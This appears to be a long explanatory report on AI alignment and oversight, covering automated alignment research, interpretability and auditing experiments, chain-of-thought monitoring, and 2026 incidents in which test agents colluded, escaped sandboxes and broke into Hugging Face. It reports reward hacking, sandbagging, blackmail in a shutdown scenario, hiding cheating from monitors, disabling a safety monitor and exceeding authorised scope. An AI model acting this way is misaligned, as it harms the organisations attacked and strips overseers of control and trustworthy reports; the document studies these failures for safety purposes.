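Using several tests to check a single handover gives less protection if the tests share assumptions. If five tests each have a one in five chance of missing a misaligned system, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases when their mistakes are independent, but one time in five when their mistakes all come from the same false assumption. A failure also makes later failures more likely, because a misaligned system would be helping to judge its successor.

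Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the plan could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. They are concerned with the overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely it is that the next system isn't pursuing a hidden objective. Some of the work behind this assessment is easy to check, such as whether the code for an experiment runs. But somebody also has to judge how much a test of honesty reveals about behaviour in situations the test didn't cover, and human judgement on such questions may be consistently wrong.

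People make mistakes of this kind without AI. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on people's approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent naming a file that contains a secret test of a model's loyalty might choose a name that reveals the file's purpose to the model. And because copies of one model share weights and training data, ten papers by ten copies may contain the same mistake.

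In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Bowkis and colleagues say alignment lacks this protection, because people might discover that an assessment was too optimistic only after releasing a dangerous system. Like the argument about having only one try, their argument is most convincing for the last few steps. But people would also have to notice a mistake about an early system before relying on that system to assess the next one.

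Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies, both unfinished. Developers could train agents on research tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks that people can't check, but they would need a way to know whether it had. Or they could use a method such as debate to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Current methods of this kind have no way to recombine the answers when their uncertainties are related, as they would be in a safety assessment.

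### AI systems that do alignment research

AI agents can already do some of the easily checked work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the problem that Burns and colleagues studied. The copies had to find better ways to use a model with half a billion weights to train one with four billion. They proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings.

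Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods on a set of chatbot preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Burns and colleagues had recovered only about 10% on the same kind of task, though with different models and data.

The agents' ideas didn't always work in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Their second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it produced no significant improvement. The agents also tried to game the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer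 to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents work on ten known faults of language models, including deception, flattery, seeking power, leaking private information, and being tricked by users into helping with something harmful. For each fault, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising training methods for a small model. The copies could see the small model's scores on three to five tests but not the questions, and a further test stayed hidden from them.

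Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance to a perfect result each method covered on each test, then took the geometric mean of these figures. A method that covers 90% of the distance on one test and 10% on another scores √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, rather than the ordinary average of 50%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by doing very well on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

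The leading methods reduced all ten faults on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and the treated models also did better than untreated ones in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For a human baseline, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On three of the seven, no human idea that preserved the model's general ability scored above zero.

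Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could learn from each result and try again. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so luck probably contributed to it. The experiment shows that agents can search through many methods for only about $4 an hour once people have decided what to measure, but not that they are better researchers than people who can also test and revise their ideas.

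A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to get a forbidden plan past a reviewer by disguising it. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. The monitor may have missed some cases, however, and Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, made the final check on suspicious ones. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

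In another experiment, close to a real handover, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to raise the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the most direct evidence so far that a model can help align a stronger one. But the two models were very close in ability, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix. Agents can't yet work this way on faults that nobody has thought to measure.

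### From safe inputs to dangerous ones

People can measure a fault only where they can afford to let it happen. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls an input "dangerous" if it gives an AI a genuine chance to go rogue successfully, and "safe" if it doesn't. A model that summarises letters on an isolated computer receives safe inputs. A much more capable one that runs a company's servers, and could copy itself elsewhere unnoticed, may receive dangerous ones. Developers need the AI to turn down such a chance although they can't safely test whether it will. Carlsmith divides the work into four steps:

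1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions on safe inputs, and that people can accurately tell whether it does.
2. Make sure that it isn't faking, which means behaving well on safe inputs in order to mislead people about what it would do on dangerous ones.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over between different kinds of safe input, until there is good reason to be confident that it will also follow instructions on the dangerous inputs it will meet.
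4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue on those inputs.

Carlsmith considers the fourth step comparatively easy and the other three very hard. He doesn't claim to have a solution and isn't sure the list counts as a plan. He hopes AI systems will do much of the scientific work the steps require.

The list does make the task smaller than some impossibility arguments suggest. Carlsmith's later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that the AI has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, not on every imaginable input. It also describes a difficulty for the fourth step. An AI with a long-term aim may look for the nearest plan that its instructions don't forbid. For example, an AI told never to copy itself to another computer might persuade an employee to make the copy.

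Weak-to-strong training and debate are attempts at Carlsmith's first step, and experiments on how training carries over to new tasks contribute to the third. None of this work provides much evidence about the second. The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments had no reason to hide what they knew. A high score is evidence of a model's ability but not of its motives, because a strong model that wanted to mislead its overseers could recover the whole performance gap from their flawed labels while still waiting for a dangerous input.

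Researchers can build a stand-in for a deceptive model by telling a model to deceive its overseer, as Engels and colleagues did. They say that training models to behave adversarially over time would be more realistic. If the overseer misses the deception, researchers learn that they need better oversight, but catching it shows only that the overseer can detect the tricks this model tried, and a superintelligence might use others. Carlsmith therefore wants to combine the study of behaviour with tools that make a model's thinking visible.

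## Experiments in reading a model's internals and reasoning

If a model might be misleading its overseers, they can't learn what it knows or intends just by asking it. Researchers therefore try to read its internal states and its written reasoning. They have had some success with both, but it is unclear how far overseers can rely on a partial reading.

### What a model knows and what it reports

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes the basic difficulty. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might know about the theft, but people watching the screen would still see a diamond.

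The developers could train a "reporter", an extra part that reads the AI's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Its training would use cases where people know the answer. The reporter might learn to give the information in those states, or it might learn to predict what a person would believe after watching the video. As with the model trained on engineers' labels for bridges, either method would give the right answers in training. The answers would differ only when the video was misleading, which is when people would most need the reporter.

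Developers could add harder training cases, but only ones where people can still find out the truth. They could also favour simpler reporters, in the hope that the honest one is simpler. But if the AI's concepts for the vault are very different from ours, translating its knowledge could be more complicated than predicting what a person would believe, especially if the AI already understands people well. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, and they could imagine a way for each of their proposals to fail. These imagined failures don't show how often training would produce the wrong kind of reporter. That depends largely on how closely a network's concepts match human ones, which researchers can investigate.

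### Correlation and cause

At each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, called features, that correspond to particular concepts. With a "probe", they take lists from texts labelled, say, French or English and fit weights that distinguish the two. Other researchers used a similar method to find chess concepts in AlphaZero. A "sparse autoencoder" is a second network that learns, without labelled texts, to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. Researchers then work out what each feature represents by examining the texts in which it appears.

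A feature that appears whenever a text is French may have no effect on what the model does. To test whether it has one, researchers change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as they expected.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) replaced the internal representation of "Spanish" in Anthropic's Claude with the one for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the model answered "French" when asked what language the passage was in. It also gave "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" as the word for hello, and the franc instead of the peseta as the old currency. But when it continued the passage, it kept writing in Spanish.

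The feature therefore affected what the model said about the language, but not which language it wrote in. A probe could not have shown this difference, because both behaviors depend on the passage being Spanish. Similarly, a feature might match what a model says about its aims without controlling what it does.

### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues found these representations with a method they call the Jacobian lens. For a given layer, they calculate how a tiny change in its list of numbers, *h*, would change the final layer's list, *f*, at that token or a later one. They average this effect, ∂*f*/∂*h*, over a thousand texts to get a grid of numbers, *J*. Multiplying a new list by *J*, and then by the weights the model uses to choose its output, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those the new list generally makes the model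 more likely to output, even if it isn't about to output them.

In one test, researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence, while the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results and ignored them without saying why. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently detected the trick without mentioning it. Christiano and colleagues wanted to recover this kind of hidden knowledge.

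The part of the model's internal state that the lens describes never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's numbers, but it can strongly affect the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into the part the lens could describe, typically 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. When they replaced the first part with the same part of another concept's representation, the new concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the rest did this in only 5%. When they suppressed the words the lens showed most strongly, the model could still answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely on questions that required several reasoning steps that it didn't write out.

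There is no accepted measure of how much of a model's computation people understand. The 10% figure doesn't measure this, because a small variation in the numbers can have a large effect. In 2025, other Anthropic researchers traced the internal steps behind individual answers and said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

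Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote one of the commentaries, repeated some of the experiments on a smaller model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Several results replicated, but those on poetry and arithmetic did not, possibly because the model was weaker or his team had made a mistake. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting what a model might be thinking, but less good at confirming it, because it will produce many false alarms.

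The lens also can find only concepts that match a single token. Nanda's team noticed that Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" appeared when Qwen read ambiguous sentences. They suspect that English-language models have the same concept, but the lens can't show it because their vocabularies have no single token for it. A superintelligence might have many concepts that no human language has a word for.

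Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour automatically, just as Claude continued writing in Spanish automatically. They therefore don't claim that all harmful reasoning would show up in the lens.

### Searching for planted faults

Researchers test whether such tools can expose a hidden fault by planting one and asking other people to look for it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

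AI investigators have done less well on the same model. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with a range of tools found the goal 13% of the time. It often failed because it settled too early on a wrong idea. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The Jacobian lens might have given them a clue. It showed the words "reward" and "bias" when the model was answering unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", and neither word appeared when the lens was used on a version without the hidden goal. Nanda was very impressed, but he warns that planting a goal may leave stronger traces than real training would.

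Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 faults, including flattery and secret political loyalties, in 56 models, four for each fault. The four models differed in how they were trained to have the fault and how they were trained not to admit it. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each attempt, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

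The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which had another AI write many different texts for the model to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed the model's internals were less effective, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%. Sometimes a tool produced good evidence that the investigator failed to use.

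The results also depended on how the researchers had planted the fault. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on one group of models, which had learned their faults from documents describing those faults. It gave little or no advantage on models that had learned from examples of the faulty behaviour and had stronger training against confessing. People who audit a real model won't know which group it resembles, so they can't tell how well the tool will work.

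An audit can do better when a person reads the evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human auditor with two hours to judge the results classified all five models correctly. The agent's reports and scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had usually detected the sabotage in individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they did.

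*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors against a team that was trying to fool them. Two of the five models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, which is called sandbagging. The auditors classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would average.

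In the same experiment, training on a single correct answer to a question from the test restored every sandbagger's full performance, without anyone first having to detect the sandbagging. The training also improved some of the harmless models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need that proof. But someone has to supply a correct answer, which may be impossible on tasks beyond human ability. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might be harder to correct.

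An audit that finds nothing is usually much weaker evidence than one that finds a fault. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and an audit would find such a goal 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4.5%. If the audit would find the goal only 13% of the time, the chance falls to 8.8%, and if the model could hide the goal completely, it stays at 10%. The 58% and 13% rates come from faults that people planted, and nobody knows how well they apply to faults that arise by accident. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs disabled the checks in a safety monitor and reported that it had fixed the monitor. Finding a fault like that is good reason not to release a model, however many other faults the audit missed.

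### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought is much easier to read than its internals because it is already in words. It also often contains some of the computation that leads to the answer. A model can carry out only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token, so writing down intermediate results helps it on hard problems. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing the words in the lens harmed a model's mathematics much less when the model could write out its working.

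Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's chain of thought, compared with 60% when it saw only that model's actions. The monitored model often wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat.

The researchers then used the monitor in training, penalising the model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Cheating fell at first, but with enough training the model learned to keep cheating without revealing it in its reasoning. The penalty applied to the evidence of cheating, so the model could avoid it by hiding the evidence.

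A chain of thought can also misdescribe a model's reasoning even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude added two numbers by estimating the size of the answer and separately working out its last digit. When they asked how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. Dehaene and Naccache point out that people also invent explanations for things they do without conscious thought.

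Tomek Korbak and colleagues (2025), from several AI companies and research institutes, called the chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. They warned that models might drift away from readable language if training rewards only their final answers, and that developers might train them to produce reasoning that merely looks good. New kinds of model might also reason in lists of numbers instead of words. Nanda adds that larger models can do more work before they write anything, so they could leave the most worrying steps out of the text. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models. This fits the warning, but one model's results can't show which of these causes is responsible.

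Developers can preserve some of the chain of thought's value by not training against the monitor that reads it. They would have to accept some visible bad reasoning that they could otherwise train away.

The same danger could arise with tools that read a model's internals. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it should say if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its principles. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "ethical" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so they had contributed to it. But if developers kept training a model until the lens showed reassuring words, those words would become weaker evidence that the model was safe.

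### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting important information. The training reduced the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4% across a range of tests. But the model sometimes wrote in its chain of thought that it was being tested. When the researchers altered its reasoning, it acted covertly less often if it reasoned that it was being tested and more often if it didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

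Großmann cites a related study in which Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models on texts describing how safety tests work. The models then refused more of the harmful requests in such tests. A model might also learn how these tests work from ordinary training data, since researchers publish descriptions of them. Its safety scores could then rise without any change in how it behaves elsewhere.

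Gurnee and colleagues tested the effect of this awareness by changing a model's internals. In their scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed internal representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%.

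By the 3/*n* rule, 180 runs without blackmail would put the 95% upper bound on the blackmail rate at about 1.7%, but this is weak evidence about real use if the model usually believed it was in a test. More runs of the same test would have lowered the bound without making it better evidence about real use.

The experiment does not prove that the model's beliefs caused the whole effect. Nanda points out that suppressing these words may have changed the model's reasoning just by stopping it from writing them. He still expects part of the effect to be real, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test. The altered model refused in about 93% of runs, usually because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend entirely on recognising the test.

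This suggests that partial readings have a modest practical use. If "fake" or "fictional" appears in the lens during a safety test, developers have reason to distrust a good result and make the test more realistic. If neither word appears, the model may not have identified the test as fake, or it may have done so in a way the lens can't detect.

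## What deployed systems did in 2025 and 2026

A model in a laboratory test may recognise the test, but developers also have records of what models did in ordinary use and when tests went wrong. They publish some of these in accounts of accidents and in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Outsiders have investigated a few of the accidents. The records describe what models did to real computers and companies, but developers choose most of what appears in them, and because nobody controlled the conditions, it is often hard to tell what caused what.

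### Models that improved

Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) gives the most hopeful reading of these records. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. In 2024 and 2025 developers greatly increased their use of reinforcement learning, and some researchers feared that this would produce models that pursued their own goals and lied about them. OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in tests, o3 lied a lot, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to game the tests that checked its code. Most of these early models would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues, but he says its worries did not hold up.

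His main measure is an automated audit. An AI auditor gets a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. Another model then scores what happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the two models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

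Anthropic used simple remedies to stop blackmail and similar behaviour. It added some training examples, reinforcement learning tasks, and synthetic data for training the scoring models. Leike says the rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there.

This is good evidence for the engineering view, because Anthropic made these improvements while understanding only a little of the models' internals. But Leike calls the audit very imperfect, and "essentially zero" may be too low. Sonnet 4.5 sometimes attempted blackmail after Gurnee and colleagues made it less likely to recognise a test. Leike thinks recognising tests explains only a minor part of the progress. Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests, and the finished model was less aware and better behaved. If it had been behaving well only because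 it recognised the tests, its behaviour should have got worse.

Anthropic rated misalignment risk "low" in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. The rating is the company's judgement of its own product. It also differs from an audit score, because a model's risk depends partly on what the model can do and what limits its developers place on it.

Leike says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models produce. When they can't, he expects the work to feel like raising a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on methods for overseeing difficult tasks with no clear right answer, and made little progress.

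Like the researchers who want to align systems in stages, he hopes to leave the alignment of superintelligence to a trusted model that does alignment research as well as people do. Claude already writes almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, managers in alignment research said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The poll shows that the tools are useful, but it did not test whether the tools' judgement can be trusted on the tasks where his team made little progress.

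### A failure caught in limited use

Leike's argument relies on developers finding faults while they are still easy to fix. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where they did. A few staff were using a model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. In one test, it was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and post the results only on Slack. The test used a public benchmark whose instructions said to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up when the restricted environment blocked them, but this one spent an hour getting out of it.

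OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries used it. The company then paused internal access to the model because its pre-deployment tests had missed this kind of failure. It turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions on long tasks, where it had tended to lose them. OpenAI also added a monitor that tracks each task as a whole, because steps that each look acceptable can do harm together.

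When OpenAI replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion.

This ordinary engineering cycle seems to have worked on a system that surprised its makers. OpenAI published the account on 20 July 2026, the same day its staff found evidence that its agents had broken into another company.

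### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced a security incident that turned out to have been caused by AI agents OpenAI was testing. The main accounts are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published in August. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from METR's report.

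The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. It had switched off its usual filters for dangerous cyber activity to measure the agents' full ability. By accident, many of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among these.

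The agents had found a way to discuss their tasks by leaving messages in a shared store of software. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already public.

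The two reports differ over why the agents did it. OpenAI emphasises that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks that most wanted to find out how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers, and hundreds of them spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI hadn't included one, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

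### What the agents wrote

The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. Another noted that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was part of the assignment.

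Ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, but one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher and ask for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. METR used an AI model to search about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human what was going on, and none of those agents did.

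The agents made little effort to hide from people. They often planned ways round automatic security checks, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified entries, mostly experiments in fooling the scoring program. But METR found only rare and weak signs of intent to deceive humans. The agents mostly wrote out their reasons in rough but recognisable English. OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

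The amount of text was a bigger obstacle than the reasoning. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators spent about $400,000 on computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol read them. Sol was one of the two models under investigation. It wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case it did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. METR says it can't rule out that Sol deliberately misled the investigators.

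Individual messages could also be hard for people to follow without a lot of context, although other agents seemed to understand them immediately. This is an early example of overseers depending on a system they have reason to distrust. They depended on it because they had too much material to read in the time available, since METR thinks a human researcher with enough time to read it would have avoided most of Sol's errors. Aguirre expects people to face the same shortage of time when they oversee much faster systems.

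### The warnings that OpenAI missed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another, and an internal team noticed some of this, along with forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

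A week later the agents' activity crashed the store. Staff then discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, closed the gaps they had found and built a new store. But the managers handling incidents did not grasp the importance of the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again.

OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July, many of the agents shut down for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI began to investigate on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. On 20 July its staff found stolen passwords and keys among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

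### Incidents at other companies

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's agents, accessed real organisations during tests. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations in tests dating back to April that people had misconfigured. Mythos 5 had also published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

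These models were newer than the ones whose good behaviour encouraged Leike, but what they did doesn't necessarily contradict him. If people tell a model to attack a practice target and accidentally connect it to the internet, it may break into a real company while believing that it is following instructions. But Hugging Face's attackers had written down that they were not following instructions.

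METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, much as aviation investigators do after a crash. Without such records, nobody can work out how many times agents misbehave per million tasks, or whether that rate is falling.

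### What ordinary practice could mend

Most of what went wrong in July has a familiar remedy:

| What went wrong | Kind of failure | Whether ordinary practice could mend it |
|---|---|---|
| Many test tasks had no intended solution | Faulty test | Yes: check the tasks and remove the bad ones |
| Supposedly isolated agents shared a software store | Misconfiguration | Yes: separate the agents |
| Staff saw warnings but testing continued | Weak monitoring and response, perhaps haste | Yes: stop until someone has explained the warning |
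| Agents exploited flaws nobody knew about | Unforeseen attack | Partly: add barriers that don't depend on one another |
| Training had rewarded cheating | Badly specified goal | Partly: correct the kinds of cheating that people find |
| Investigators couldn't read all the evidence | Limited comprehension | Not yet: the AI readers were unreliable |

None of the first four required anyone to understand the model's internals. In that respect the incident resembles Chernobyl, where engineers had already seen the fault. This incident is poor evidence that advanced AI fails in ways people can't understand, because the agents' behaviour was easy enough to explain once someone looked.

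The fifth failure is harder to fix. OpenAI describes an agent that was asked during training to recreate a hidden program. The agent gained access to the program, copied it and received a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that cheating and attempts to probe forbidden systems had increased during the training that produced the research model. Better barriers would have contained the agents, but they would still have tried to escape. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security.

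OpenAI says it fixes the vast majority of the cheats it sees. It also reports that in early experiments with ExploitGym, the research model's tendency to attack forbidden systems fell to less than 1% of its previous level when it had the instructions and software that customers get. But these experiments tested a kind of failure that had already happened, so they are weaker evidence about new kinds.

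Calling a failure a misconfiguration can also make it sound less serious than it is. Gaps in restricted environments mattered much more once a model would search for an hour, or a group of agents for days, instead of giving up before reaching them. So as systems become more capable, engineers have to make fewer mistakes to keep them equally safe.

AI developers were still making basic mistakes in 2026. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes training runs in which OpenAI accidentally let the grading models see the chains of thought. Anthropic had made the same mistake. Grading chains of thought can teach a model to hide its reasoning, but OpenAI's analysis found little sign of damage, and Redwood mostly agreed with it.

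### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. In August it suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Many other jobs involving Astra, its next model, stayed paused until they met stricter security rules, because OpenAI had determined that Astra models might have a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. The extra monitoring required 20% more computing during development, according to eWeek.

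The new measures did not prevent another incident. Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools. Later that month, Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what people had authorised it to do.

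The tests before release caught the fault in this case, and OpenAI gave up a product launch because of them. The pauses also show that people can still stop these systems, and that a company will sometimes do so even when it hurts its business. But the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market was much like the one its predecessors had shown in July, so two months of urgent work had not removed it. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop and restart. A company with less money or a closer rival might have decided differently.

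### Arguing for safety in advance

In most of these cases, developers went ahead unless somebody found a reason to stop. With a safety case, the developer must instead give good reasons for going ahead. The UK's AI Safety Institute defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes "a compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Anthropic adopts this definition in a set of safety case sketches. Engineers already write safety cases in other fields where failures can kill people.

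In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before frontier training runs continue. Such a requirement might have helped in July. If OpenAI had needed a safety case before it resumed testing on 7 July, it would probably have included the claims that agents could not reach the internet, that they could not contact one another, and that staff would notice if they did either. Staff already had evidence against all three. An alert that seems minor to the person on call looks more serious when it contradicts a claim that the safety case depends on. But this works only if someone outside the team that wants to run the test examines the safety case and can refuse permission.

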